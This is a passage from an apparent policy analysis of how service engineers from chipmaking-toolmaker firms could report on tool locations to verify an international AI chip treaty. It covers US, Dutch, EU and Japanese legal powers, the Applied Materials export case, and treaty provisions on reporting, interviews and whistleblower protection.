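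The new clause could reach many existing customers fairly quickly. Each purchase from Applied Materials under its standard terms is governed by the version in force on the purchase date, so a customer would accept the clause with its next order. KLA can change a contract only if both sides sign, but its maintenance cover in China lasts 12 months and doesn't renew automatically. Either side can end it with 90 days' notice. KLA could therefore move all its Chinese maintenance customers to new terms within about a year.

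Customers with negotiated agreements could refuse a new clause for longer, and those who never order parts or service would have no reason to sign anything. A new clause also would not automatically release an engineer from promises about earlier visits. That would require the fab's agreement or a change in the law.

### Why toolmakers would resist

Toolmakers depend on information from their customers. Applied Materials asks each buyer for a two-year forecast of its equipment orders, updated every quarter. If a fab expected its forecasts to reach a treaty verifier, it might make them vaguer or stop sharing them. It might also restrict the tool data that Applied Materials uses to develop new products. Reporting to a verifier could therefore cost a toolmaker future sales as well as service income.

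This pressure would vary by toolmaker and by tool. A fab that disliked reporting could move some of its etching and deposition orders from Applied Materials to Lam Research or Tokyo Electron, but it can buy EUV machines only from ASML. ASML could therefore insist on a reporting clause for its most advanced machines with little risk of losing the order. Applied Materials probably couldn't, and neither company could easily insist on one for an old tool that an independent firm was willing to repair.

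A toolmaker might still accept reporting if the alternative were a complete ban on servicing. Baazil and Koc claim that ASML proposed such a trade, which ASML denies. Toolmakers also have ordinary reasons to want to know where their tools are. They can't sell maintenance for a tool they have lost track of, and losing track of it may put them in breach of export controls.

A uniform legal duty to report would suit toolmakers better than a voluntary scheme, partly because their contracts contain an exception for disclosures that the law requires. That exception doesn't protect an engineer who volunteers information, so under a voluntary scheme the most cooperative company would take the greatest legal risk. Under a legal duty, every company could tell an angry customer that it had no choice. The duty would have to cover independent repair firms and toolmakers in every treaty party, including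 China, or fabs could avoid reporting by switching to them.

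## Could home states oblige engineers to report or testify?

A home state could probably make its toolmakers report what their engineers see, and make some of the engineers testify. Officials in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan can already demand records and answers when they enforce export controls. But legislators did not design these powers for a treaty, and an official who gets an answer may not be free to pass it to an international verifier. The powers are weakest over engineers who are citizens and residents of the host state, as most of those in China probably are.

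### The engineer, the employer and the tool

A home state can reach service work through the engineer, the engineer's employer or the tool.

A home state's authority over an engineer comes from nationality or residence. In the 1920s Harry Blackmer, an American oil executive living in France, refused to come home to testify in a trial arising from the Teapot Dome bribery scandal. A court fined him $60,000, and the Supreme Court upheld the fine in 1932. American courts can still summon a citizen or resident from abroad as a witness.

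The employer is often easier to reach than the engineer. A Dutch official who wants to know about a visit to a fab in Shanghai may be able to get the service report from ASML's files in Veldhoven without finding the engineer. A state that controls tools and parts also has some influence over people or firms with no other connection to it, such as a Chinese repair firm that needs a component from abroad.

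The answers below assume that the home state has passed a law for the purpose.

| Who services the tool in China | Can a home state forbid the work? | Can it make the person testify? | Can it get the service records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch engineer flown in by ASML | Yes | Yes, at least once back home | Yes, from ASML |
| American engineer employed by ASML | Yes, through ASML's Dutch licences | Yes, an American court can summon them | Yes, from ASML |
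| Chinese engineer hired by ASML in Shanghai | Yes, by restricting ASML | No, unless they travel | Yes, if ASML keeps copies outside China |
| Chinese independent repair firm | Only by withholding parts and software | No | No |

### The American rule on servicing Chinese fabs

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, used nationality to stop service work. It required "US persons" to get a licence before servicing tools in certain Chinese fabs, even if the tool was Japanese and US export law did not otherwise cover it. US persons include citizens, permanent residents and companies organised under American law. ArentFox Schiff's *Prohibited US Person Activities* (2022), a law firm's summary, lists the fabs as those making logic chips at 16/14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors, and those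 making the more advanced kinds of memory. Within days, American toolmakers withdrew engineers from some Chinese fabs.

A year later, BIS made the rule on individuals much narrower in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The text in force in August 2026 is in eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, under *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*. An individual American no longer needs a licence under the chip provisions if they work for a company based in the United States or in a listed friendly country, such as the Netherlands or Japan. The exemption doesn't apply if a Chinese company owns most of the employer.

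An American freelancer repairing etch tools in an advanced Chinese fab would need a licence to do the work for a Chinese repair firm, but not for Tokyo Electron. The rule originally depended on nationality, but now depends mainly on the employer. The exemption covers only individuals, so Applied Materials itself still needs a licence.

The rule also gives companies a reason to find out what a fab makes. BIS expects them to check public information, market data, the item's capabilities and the customer's statements about end use. For some items, they need a licence even if they don't know whether the fab makes advanced chips. The resulting files could be valuable to a verifier, but the rule doesn't require anyone to report what they find.

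Such a ban removes engineers from the fabs that a verifier would most want them to describe. A licence with a reporting condition would keep them there, as the 1975 plan for IBM's staff in Moscow was meant to do. But a company that doesn't want the licence can turn down the job and report nothing. BIS also can't use its power to forbid future visits to make engineers answer questions about visits they have already made.

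An awkward exception covers Americans conducting law-enforcement or intelligence operations for their government. It may just be careful drafting, but a host state looking for a reason to distrust American engineers could quote it.

### What American officials can demand

Exporters must keep records of controlled transactions, including notes and correspondence, for five years and produce them if BIS asks. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS officials can also subpoena a person to appear and testify, and a court can enforce the subpoena. Under existing law, an engineer back from China might therefore have to say where a tool was, if BIS was enforcing export controls at the time.

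A treaty verifier couldn't use this power as the law stands, because the questions would have to serve the purposes of the 2018 Act, which do not include checking another state's chip production under a treaty. The Act also keeps much of what BIS collects confidential unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest. Congress would have to add treaty verification to the purposes for which officials can issue a subpoena, and allow them to share the answers with the verifier.

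Congress has done something similar for two other treaties. Under the laws and regulations that implement the Chemical Weapons Convention, chemical companies send BIS annual declarations. A plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of phosgene, a poison gas with many industrial uses, must declare it, and the government passes the information to the treaty's inspectors in The Hague. The rules for the IAEA's Additional Protocol require companies to report certain nuclear research, manufacturing and exports. In an export report, the company states what it sent, how much, and where the buyer intends to use it. With serial numbers added, the report would be close to an entry in a tool register.

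In both cases the duty falls on the company, and the government sees the report before the inspectors do. The United States kept the right to exclude activities of direct national security significance when it joined the Additional Protocol. A home state with a similar right under a chip treaty could withhold reports about a friendly country's fab. A toolmaker would also be reporting on a customer's plant, so it would have more to lose and be less sure of the facts than a chemical company, which mostly reports on its own.

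### Applied Materials' shipments to SMIC

BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) shows how much investigators can learn from a toolmaker's own files. The case concerned ion implanters, which bombard a wafer with ions. Applied Materials had been building the main modules in Massachusetts and shipping them directly to SMIC. In September 2020 BIS told the company it needed a licence to send many items to SMIC, and in December BIS extended the requirement to everything covered by US export rules.

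Applied Materials then sent partly built modules and the remaining parts to South Korea, where workers finished and tested them before shipping them to China. Its trade specialists believed the modules counted as foreign-made because this work had "substantially transformed" them. That test comes from customs law and is not part of the export rules. BIS counted 54 illegal shipments and two attempted ones, worth about $126 million in all.

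The company's documents let BIS reconstruct the decisions as well as the shipments. The day after the first notice, a managing director wrote that "we need to go into hyper drive" on Korea. The compliance software automatically blocked shipments to SMIC, and staff overrode the block if a shipment passed their checklist. Papers attached to earlier containers had listed SMIC as the customer and China as the destination. BIS could therefore work out where the modules were going without asking anyone who had installed them.

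Such files are likely to be less useful for finding an undeclared fab. Applied Materials was open internally about who the customer was, and BIS concluded that the company had misunderstood the law. But if a front company lied to the toolmaker, the toolmaker's records would contain the same lie throughout.

The investigation was also slow. The order came in February 2026, about three and a half years after the last attempted shipment in July 2022. In that time, even a small undeclared fab could print millions of AI dies.

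Applied Materials paid $252.5 million, twice the value of the goods. BIS said this was the legal maximum, and that the compliance staff and executives responsible no longer worked for the company. According to TrendForce, Applied Materials said the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had closed their investigations without action.

A penalty tied to the value of a transaction would be a poor way to enforce a duty to report. A service visit might be worth only $20,000, so a fine of twice its value would hardly deter a toolmaker. American law sets an alternative fixed maximum, but it is only a few hundred thousand dollars per violation. By contrast, Applied Materials estimated that losing all of SMIC's business would cost it more than $1 billion a year. A much stronger deterrent in the settlement is that BIS can cut off the company's exports for three years if it fails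 to pay or to complete two audits on time.

The audit requirement is a limited duty to report. Applied Materials must audit its compliance on all US-regulated shipments of chipmaking equipment to or within China, first for 2026 and then for 2027. It must send BIS the results and, where an audit finds a possible violation, the relevant documents. It must also keep an anonymous hotline for staff. A treaty could adopt most of this procedure, but an annual audit due six months after the year ends would be too late to report a missing scanner.

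US export rules forbid anyone to service an item they know was exported illegally, so an engineer who knows about the case of the 54 implanters would appear to need BIS's permission to repair one. The House Select Committee on the CCP wants BIS to use the same prohibition against foreign engineers in advanced Chinese fabs, arguing that the fabs have probably acquired some of their equipment illegally. This would extend American law to a Dutch engineer because of the machine being serviced, but it would be hard to enforce against someone who never visits the United States.

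### What five toolmakers gave Congress

The committee got customer data from all five leading toolmakers, and the public record shows no subpoena. It wrote to them in November 2024 with a deadline of 1 December. IO+'s *European interests in chip industry further pressured by U.S. Congress's demands* (2024), an article on a Dutch technology news site, reported that the committee had taken no legal action to force them to answer, but that ASML hardly had a choice because it had 8,000 employees in the United States. The Dutch trade ministry left it to ASML to decide what to share.

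Lam Research missed the first deadline and then a second that it had agreed to, according to a letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025). The committee set a third deadline, 21 February 2025, and warned that it might use "compulsory process", meaning a subpoena. In its final report, in October 2025, the committee said that all five companies had cooperated. The disclosures were therefore legally voluntary, but at least one company made them under threat of a subpoena.

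The committee's *Letter to Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturers on Sales to China* (2024) lists what it asked for:

- revenue from China, including services, with separate figures for restricted customers, state-owned customers and distributors
- the top 30 Chinese customers by revenue
- each US export licence application since January 2021, with the intended end user
- the number of tools of each model shipped to China each year, and the most advanced process each could support
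- the number of export-compliance staff in China
- the locations of factories, and any plans to move production abroad

It didn't ask for serial numbers, building addresses, service visits or anything an engineer had seen. The answers could show that a company was a large customer or that sales of a particular scanner had risen. ASML's figures showed that Chinese orders for its NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for two newer immersion models fell to zero because of export restrictions. A verifier can at least learn from such totals which machines to look for.

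Even at this level, the data were hard to compare. The companies' financial years ended at different times. Applied Materials used an earlier list of restricted customers than the others and left out those customers' known affiliates, so the committee had to exclude it from several comparisons. One company reported 196 licence applications for SMIC and its restricted affiliates, of which BIS had approved 110 and refused 22, but the data didn't specify the items. A treaty would need a common reporting form and date, or the verifier would spend much of its time reconciling differences in bookkeeping.

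The committee's proposals came closer to using toolmakers' staff as monitors. The committee wanted BIS to require toolmakers to routinely inspect Chinese fabs to verify that the tools were making only unrestricted chips. Repair engineers would struggle to do this, so the toolmakers would probably have to send process specialists. Toolmakers would also have to report the locations of tracked tools to BIS when they suspected a violation.

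It was much less favorable to service engineers from the other side. It argued for keeping Chinese tools out of fabs that use American or allied ones, partly because servicing contracts would give Chinese staff access to sensitive sites. Under a treaty with reciprocal duties, China, as those engineers' home state, could require reports from them too.

### Dutch and European law

The Netherlands and the European Union control service work mainly through licences. Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt)* (2024), Dutch government answers to the lower house of parliament, describes a licence requirement that extends to services and specific spare parts. EU law treats sending controlled software abroad electronically as an export, so a toolmaker can't avoid the rules by sending an update over the internet. The Dutch government could make reporting a condition of these licences.

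EU law already requires some engineers to report. The 2021 dual-use regulation controls civilian goods with military uses. Under it, a person or company about to give technical help with a listed item must notify the authorities if they know the item is intended for certain prohibited uses, including nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The duty applies to a Dutch resident working in China as well as to the employer, but generally not to a Chinese engineer who lives there.

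It would rarely cover an ordinary service visit, because the regulation exempts the minimum help needed to install, operate, maintain or repair an item that already has an export licence. The exemption makes sense for ordinary trade, since an export licence is of little use if nobody may install or run the machine, but it excludes the visits on which an engineer might notice a breach of a chip treaty. Lawmakers would have to stop applying the exemption to reporting and add forbidden chip production to the uses that require notification.

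Dutch officials could get information beyond what companies chose to notify. EU law requires records of exports and technical assistance to be kept available for at least five years. Under general Dutch administrative law, an official supervising compliance with a statute can demand information from anyone, and people must cooperate unless a professional or statutory duty of secrecy prevents it. An engineer's confidentiality agreement with a fab probably doesn't count as such a duty. So if parliament put the treaty's reporting rules into a statute and appointed officials to supervise compliance, those officials would already have much of the power needed to question engineers.

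Even if a home state could make engineers answer questions, it might not share the answers with a verifier. In 2026 the Dutch foreign ministry said that it regularly exchanged export-control information with partner countries, including the United States, but that Dutch authorities made their own enforcement decisions. A verifier would want a legal right to receive the information.

European governments also worry about American law reaching their companies directly. The Dutch government was asked in the Tweede Kamer whether Dutch or European instruments could protect companies from it. The best-known instrument, the EU blocking statute of 1996, forbids European companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex. These are mainly American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, so the statute doesn't stop ASML from obeying American chip controls or answering Congress. The EU could add those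 controls to the annex, but ASML would then have to break either European or American law. A duty to report or testify would avoid this conflict if it came from a treaty that EU states had joined and put into their own law.

### Japanese law

Japan regulates service work through its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. In July 2023 the trade ministry added 23 kinds of advanced chipmaking equipment to the goods that need an export licence. A Japanese engineer who passes on technical knowledge about a controlled tool may also need permission, even if no tool crosses a border. But, like the EU, Japan exempts the minimum technology needed to install, operate, maintain or repair a lawfully exported item. A similar exemption appears in the lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate export controls, so other home states probably have one too.

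The United States limits the supply of all tools and services to the Chinese firms on its lists, and the Select Committee found that no ally, including the Netherlands and Japan, had comparable limits. Tokyo Electron and ASML may therefore still have engineers in fabs that American companies have had to leave, which makes Japanese and Dutch cooperation especially important to a verifier.

The Japanese ministry can demand reports from anyone involved in a transaction under the Act, and can enter business premises to inspect records and question people. Refusing to answer or giving a false answer can be an offence. Japan can therefore also compel Tokyo Electron's staff to answer questions, but only as far as the Act's purposes require. Japan's legislature would have to extend the power to cover the treaty.

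### Engineers who volunteer

A verifier would also want to hear from engineers nobody had thought to question. American and European law protects some of them against claims for disclosing secrets.

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a person disclose a trade secret in confidence to an American official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. It does not cover disclosure to an international verifier, so the engineer would have to go to the government first and hope that it passed the information on, unless Congress added the verifier to the Act.

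The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers current and former workers as well as contractors. It protects them from retaliation and from liability for breaking secrecy agreements, if they reasonably believe the disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach. But it applies only to breaches in certain areas of EU law, and they must normally report through their employer or a designated authority. The EU's trade-secrets directive also protects people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. These laws would probably protect an engineer in Veldhoven once EU law made the hidden production a reportable breach and named the verifier as a recipient of reports, but a court in Shanghai would not have to follow either directive.

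The Select Committee went further and proposed paying people, including people in China, for information about serious export-control violations. The Securities and Exchange Commission already pays informants 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in large cases. At those rates, an informant in the Applied Materials case could have received $25 million to $76 million. Rewards of this size might persuade an engineer to risk their career, but they would also attract false reports. A host state could more easily portray a paid informant as a spy, so a treaty that relied on open reporting should probably protect engineers without paying them for reports.

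### When an engineer can refuse to answer

Some engineers will have broken the law themselves. An American who serviced an advanced fab for a Chinese company without a licence could be admitting a crime by describing the visit, and the Fifth Amendment lets them refuse to testify. Prosecutors can overcome the refusal by promising not to use the testimony, or anything they learn from it, against the witness. Companies don't have this privilege, so Applied Materials couldn't withhold its service records on the same grounds.

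Fear of prosecution abroad is a weaker ground for refusing to testify. In *United States v. Balsys* (1998), the Supreme Court held that this fear generally doesn't entitle a witness to invoke the Fifth Amendment. An American court could therefore order an engineer to describe a Chinese fab even if Chinese prosecutors would treat the description as a crime. The engineer would be safe at home but might never be able to return to China.

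European law gives similar protection against domestic prosecution. In *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights found that a former head of the brewer Guinness had an unfair trial because prosecutors used answers he had been legally obliged to give government inspectors. Officials may therefore be able to compel answers for inspection purposes if prosecutors can't use them against the witness. A verifier would give up little by accepting this limit, because its aim is to find a fab rather than convict an engineer. The home state should make this protection automatic, because negotiating immunity with each witness could take months.

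Data protection would be an obstacle mainly if the request came from another country. A service record that names an engineer contains personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. A company may process such data to meet a legal obligation, but only one set by EU or member-state law. An order from a foreign court or authority is enforceable only if an international agreement supports it, although the company may have other grounds for sending the data. A treaty could serve as that agreement. The verifier could also start with records that replace names with code numbers, since it usually needs to know when someone saw a scanner before it needs to know who did.

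### Engineers who live in the host state

These powers would be of little use with a Chinese engineer whom ASML hired in Shanghai. Neither a Dutch nor an American court can compel such a person to appear. ASML could order the engineer to fly to Veldhoven for an interview and dismiss them for refusing, but the engineer might well rather lose the job than give evidence against their own government. Chinese law may also forbid the engineer from answering the interviewers' questions.

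The engineer's ordinary paperwork is easier to obtain. The home state could require ASML to include the tool's serial number, exact location and counter readings in every service report, and to keep a copy in the Netherlands. ASML would then be responsible for passing these facts to the verifier. The local engineer would only record the details of a repair, as many already do, and wouldn't have to decide whether anything looked suspicious. But the host state could tell the engineer what to write.

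To check the reports, the home state could require a toolmaker to send a home-state resident to see each important tool once a year. Suppose a treaty covers 1,000 scanners in one host state, and a visiting engineer can check two a week for 45 weeks a year. Each engineer could then check 90, so 12 could cover them all. They could testify at home under home-state law, and they would cost the toolmaker far less than the price of a single scanner. The host state would still decide whether to give them visas.

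## What would the treaty have to say?

A treaty could at least set rules for visas. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives a state 30 days to issue inspectors visas valid for at least two years. The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), the template for the Additional Protocol, sets a similar deadline. Neither rule helps a toolmaker's engineer. A chip treaty that relied on engineers would need its own clauses on who must report, what they must report, where a verifier may question them, and how the parties will protect them. Published proposals contain many of these provisions, but mostly for people other than engineers.

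### What the proposals cover

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, has published a full draft treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. A technical body would verify compliance under an Executive Council. The council's only members at first would be those two states, and it could act only if both agreed.

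Under Article VI, the technical body would monitor the production of AI chips and their high-bandwidth memory, from fabrication to assembly. A fab it couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The article leaves the monitoring methods to an annex that still has to be written, and that annex could include a duty on service engineers.

Article VI also restricts sales of chipmaking tools, more tightly than sales of chips. The technical body would normally approve a sale of AI chips between parties, but a sale of tools would need the consent of the whole Executive Council. Scher and colleagues explain that chips become outdated within a few years, while a state that built up a chip industry and then left the agreement could keep producing chips for many more.

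The draft's definition of these tools covers equipment "used to fabricate, test, assemble, or package AI chips", and parties remain free to sell each other tools for other advanced chips. But the same immersion scanner can make car chips or AI chips, so a buyer could escape the rule by declaring that the scanner is for car chips. The annex would have to list tools by what they can do rather than by their intended use.

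The draft is much stricter about chips. Each party would have 120 days to submit a register of its larger chip clusters, with serial numbers where available, and would then update it at least every 90 days. Each party would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. A broken chip would count as working until the technical body certified its destruction. If the same rules covered scanners, the verifier would have most of a tool register.

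Engineers might be covered by Article IX, which provides for interviews with researchers who have worked on restricted subjects or work on neighbouring ones. The restricted subjects include advances in making AI chips, so a process specialist from Lam Research might qualify, but someone who replaces pumps probably wouldn't. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues consider extending the monitoring to engineers in chip manufacturing, but suggest that monitoring the companies would be cheaper. Neither the articles nor the commentary names toolmakers' staff, and the closest reference is a footnote that includes ASML's 44,000 employees in a count of people working in AI hardware.

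Article X fits a visiting engineer better. It protects whistleblowers, including contractors and suppliers, and cancels any non-disclosure agreement that would stop them reporting a violation. Parties would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. But the article doesn't oblige anyone to report.

It is also unclear how much action an engineer's report would lead to. Under the same article, a state would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, but only if the Executive Council had agreed by consensus. China or the United States could therefore veto an inspection of its own fabs. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states no right to refuse a challenge inspection, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points out that nobody has ever requested one.

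Other proposals discuss personnel more generally. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think interviews and whistleblower programmes could check claims about chip production as well as AI models. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, count whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence as three of six layers of verification, and expect them to be ready before the technical layers. They are unsure how well these three would work, because interviews fail if people can lie undetected, and whistleblowing fails if only a few loyal people know the secret. A service engineer from another country seems more promising on both counts, since the cheating state didn't choose them for loyalty and they may not know the secret.

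*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) comes closest to describing a register of chipmaking tools. Under its hypothetical treaty, states would report the location, specifications and unique identifier of each advanced AI chip "and of the machines that make them". Verifiers would look for undeclared fabs by monitoring suppliers' sales, using satellites and making challenge inspections. Baker supplements these methods with "broad interview authority" but doesn't specify whom it would cover. Baker uses the scheme to show that methods from nuclear arms control could work for AI and doesn't recommend it as policy.

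Scher's 2026 paper lists 28 ways to verify research restrictions. Two involve working with chipmakers and companies that sell chip-design software, but none involves toolmakers' engineers. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for AI agreements. By its count, two include export controls on fab equipment, three include fab inspections, and none includes both.

That paper also gives a reason not to hurry. It argues that nobody can yet build a covert fab for frontier AI chips, because it would be too large and complex, and that tracking tools will matter more as dangerous AI comes to need less computing power. This is persuasive for the best chips but less so for 7-nanometre chips, which a state could make with tools it already owns.

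### "Any facility personnel"

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview "any facility personnel" to establish relevant facts, with representatives of the inspected state present (Verification Annex, Part II, paragraph 46). Scher cites this right as a precedent for interviewing researchers. The inspected state can object to a question as irrelevant. If the chief inspector disagrees, the inspectors put the question in writing and the state replies.

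The Convention doesn't define "facility personnel", so it is unclear whether the phrase would cover an ASML engineer visiting a Chinese fab. The word "any" favours a broad reading, and so does the purpose of the interviews, since a contractor who has just repaired a machine may know more about it than anyone on the fab's payroll. But "personnel" often means an organisation's own staff, and a state that didn't want the interview would insist on that meaning.

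The fab could also point to another part of the same treaty. Acts Online's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* reproduces a clause that lets inspectors investigating an alleged use of chemical weapons interview eyewitnesses, medical staff and other people who have been in contact with possible victims. A lawyer for the fab would argue that because the drafters included outsiders in that clause, they must have chosen to leave them out of paragraph 46.

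Even if the engineer counted, the right to question them would probably last only as long as the inspection. Paragraph 46 is one of the rules for conducting an inspection, so it would apply to an engineer who is in the building at the time, but it gives inspectors no clear right to question the same engineer in Eindhoven a week later. A chip treaty could avoid both problems by covering "any person who has worked on a listed tool at the facility in the past five years, whoever employs them".

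### Learning from nuclear export declarations

*Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol* (Goodman and Stern, 2023) explains that the Protocol's reports on nuclear equipment exports help the IAEA judge whether a state's other declarations are consistent and complete. The importing state must confirm the details of a shipment if the IAEA asks. If the agency finds an inconsistency, it can ask to visit the location the state confirmed.

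Two accounts of the same delivery are useful even when one is false. Baker gives the example of Syria, which told the IAEA it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms. The shipping documents gave the purpose as acid filtration. Syria had also cancelled the remaining deliveries after the destruction of a building that the IAEA concluded was very likely a secret reactor.

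The Protocol's timetable would be much too slow for chip tools. The exporting state reports every quarter, within 60 days of the quarter's end, so the IAEA might not hear about equipment shipped on 1 January until 30 May. The importer then has another 60 days to answer a request for confirmation. By 30 May, three hidden scanners could have printed nearly 700,000 AI dies, even at the minimum rate estimated earlier.

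Shipping records and export declarations are out of date as soon as the buyer moves the equipment, so a chip treaty would also need service engineers' reports.

The Protocol is a poor model for interviews. Baker says it gives the IAEA wide authority to interview people, and Scher and colleagues also say the agency's inspectors can interview operators. But the list of what inspectors may do on a visit in the IAEA's model text doesn't include interviews. It includes observation, sampling and the examination of records, among other things, and allows further "objective measures" that the agency's board has approved. Inspectors may well ask questions in practice, and a cooperative state will let them. A chip treaty should put the right to interview in writing, because inspectors will need it most when a state resists.

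### Who reports, what and how fast

The duty to report should depend on the work, not the employer, so that it covers independent repair firms as well as toolmakers. It should apply to anyone who installs, services, upgrades, moves or removes a listed tool, and to the companies that supply its parts. Where a fab maintains its own tools, the fab would have to report, which is much less useful because the verifier would be relying on the party it is checking.

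The engineer's employer should send the reports, because it has the records of earlier visits and can check an address against the list of declared fabs, which an engineer may never have seen. But an employer might also withhold a report to keep a customer, so the engineer needs the right to report directly to the verifier.

These deadlines would suit the different facts:

| Fact | Who reports it | Deadline |
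|---|---|---|
| Planned installation, move or removal of a tool | The tool's owner and the company doing the work | 14 days before |
| Serial number, location and status at a service visit | The service company | Monthly |
| Tool missing, or found at an undeclared address | The service company | 72 hours after the visit |

The 14-day deadline comes from MIRI's rule for moving chips. The other two deadlines are a judgement about what a company could manage. Shorter ones would gain little, because the main delay is the time between visits. If an engineer sees a scanner every six months and the fab removes it the day after a visit, half a year may pass before anyone notices. Cutting the deadline from 60 days to three would save about two months, while doubling the number of visits would save three months.

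Monthly reports on every tool would also protect engineers. Because companies would report every visit, an entry that exposed a missing scanner would be among hundreds that look the same. If companies reported only suspicious visits, each report would amount to an accusation, and the fab could look up which engineer had been there.

The verifier then needs a step short of a challenge inspection, since it can't work out from a missing scanner which building to search. It could ask the state to produce the scanner. Scher and colleagues would give a state 36 hours to acknowledge another party's concern and five days to clarify it. Five days would be enough to show inspectors a scanner in a storeroom, but probably not to dismantle one in a secret fab, bring it back and get it running again.

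### Where to hold the interview, and who attends

| Place | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| In the fab | The engineer can point to the tool | The host state's officials are listening |
| In the home state, after the visit | The engineer can speak more freely | No use for engineers who live in the host state |
| In a third country | Might suit engineers who live in the host state | They need permission to travel, and have to go back |

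Interviews in the fab are best for simple facts that inspectors can check at once, such as which bay a scanner used to stand in. Questions that might embarrass the host state should wait until the engineer is home. An engineer with a family in Shanghai is hardly freer to speak during an afternoon in a third country, so the treaty could allow interviews there for people who want them, without relying on them.

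The MIRI draft allows a researcher's home state to oversee an interview to prevent misconduct. A Dutch official would oversee a Dutch engineer's interview, but a Chinese engineer whom ASML hired in Shanghai would presumably have to speak in front of a Chinese official, who represents the government under investigation. The treaty should let the engineer choose a lawyer or companion instead, and exclude the host state's officials from interviews outside its territory.

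It is harder to decide whether the toolmaker's lawyers should attend. They can stop an engineer from accidentally revealing ASML's secrets, but they also work for a company that wants to keep its customer. One solution is to let them attend the part of the interview about how the tool works and have them leave before the part about the fab. The host state will want something in return for staying away. It could receive the verifier's questions and a summary of the answers, without names, once inspectors had finished any visit that the answers led to.

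### Limits that protect trade secrets

Both existing treaties limit what inspectors can learn. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors may request only the information they need for the inspection. The Additional Protocol lets a state arrange "managed access" to protect commercial secrets, for example by covering equipment, but this can't stop the IAEA from doing what it must to check for undeclared nuclear work.

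A chip treaty could go further and limit the verifier to a closed list of questions. Engineers would answer questions about a tool's identity, location, status, running hours and upgrades, but not about process recipes, customers' names or yield. Leaving out yield would weaken verification, since it was the largest uncertainty in estimating output from scanners. But fabs guard it closely, and including it could lose the treaty the support of every chipmaker.

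The treaty would also have to govern what the verifier does with the answers. Scher and colleagues' draft would have the technical body pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Beijing would therefore receive details of a TSMC fab, and Washington would receive details of an SMIC fab. The same rule could send an engineer's report about a Chinese fab to the Chinese government. Another paragraph of the same article in the draft protects whistleblowers' identities, but the draft doesn't settle which rule prevails. For engineers' reports, the treaty should state that protecting identities comes first.

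### Immunity and protection from reprisal

The Chemical Weapons Convention's immunity rules give inspectors much the same immunity as diplomats but do not cover the people they interview. Article X of the MIRI draft is a better starting point because it forbids reprisals including dismissal, blacklisting, lawsuits, prosecution, visa cancellation and restrictions on movement. It also covers relatives and close associates.

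However, it protects people who provide credible information about a violation or a serious danger. An engineer who reports that ten scanners are where they should be, or truthfully answers that nothing looked unusual, hasn't done that. The protection should cover every required report and every honest answer, including mistaken ones. Otherwise an engineer would have to work out whether the fab was cheating before knowing whether it was safe to speak.

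This protection should also outlast the treaty. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention keep their immunity for official acts after they leave the country, and engineers need a similar promise in case the host state withdraws and searches old reports. Immunity for an engineer's own offences could stay within the limits that home-state courts already apply to compelled testimony.

Enforcing any of this against a great power would be difficult. Under the MIRI draft, mistreating a whistleblower violates the agreement, but the Executive Council decides by consensus how to respond. The treaty could at least let the other parties respond without the offender's vote, for instance by stopping service on its chip tools.

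### Why the host state's consent matters

A treaty binds only the states that join it. Suppose the Netherlands and the United States agree, without China, that ASML's engineers will report what they see in Shanghai. A Dutch engineer who sends in a serial number is then passing information about Chinese industry to a foreign body, and China can treat the engineer as an informant. If China has joined, it has promised to allow such reports, and it would break the treaty by punishing the engineer. China's consent also lets the verifier confront it openly with an engineer's report, which the verifier could hardly do with a report from a secret source.

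The treaty would have to protect human sources explicitly, because a general promise not to obstruct verification wouldn't be enough. Arms control treaties commonly forbid interference with "national technical means", and the MIRI draft does the same. But Scher and colleagues define these as satellites, signals interception and other remote sensing, so the ban wouldn't stop a state from taking an engineer's notebook at the airport.

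Signing the treaty wouldn't automatically change the host state's own law, either, so its police and courts might keep applying older secrecy rules. Each party should therefore have to amend those rules before the first reports are due and show the verifier the new text. If a party agrees to reporting in principle but keeps delaying the amendment, that is an early sign of how it will treat engineers.

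### If the toolmaker's home state stays out

A treaty between only the United States and China could bind Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and China's own toolmakers, but not ASML in the Netherlands or Tokyo Electron in Japan. Engineers at those two companies could still volunteer information, but the Dutch and Japanese governments would not be obliged to compel reports, allow interviews on their soil or stop an employer from suing a witness.

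The MIRI draft would be especially weak here because its rule on tools restricts what parties sell, not what they buy. If the Netherlands stayed out, ASML could sell a scanner to a Chinese fab without either government breaking that rule, although the technical body would still be generally tasked with preventing unmonitored supply chains. An export declaration modelled on the Additional Protocol would fail too, since the importer only confirms what an exporting party has declared. The treaty should therefore require each party to declare the tools it imports, wherever they come from.

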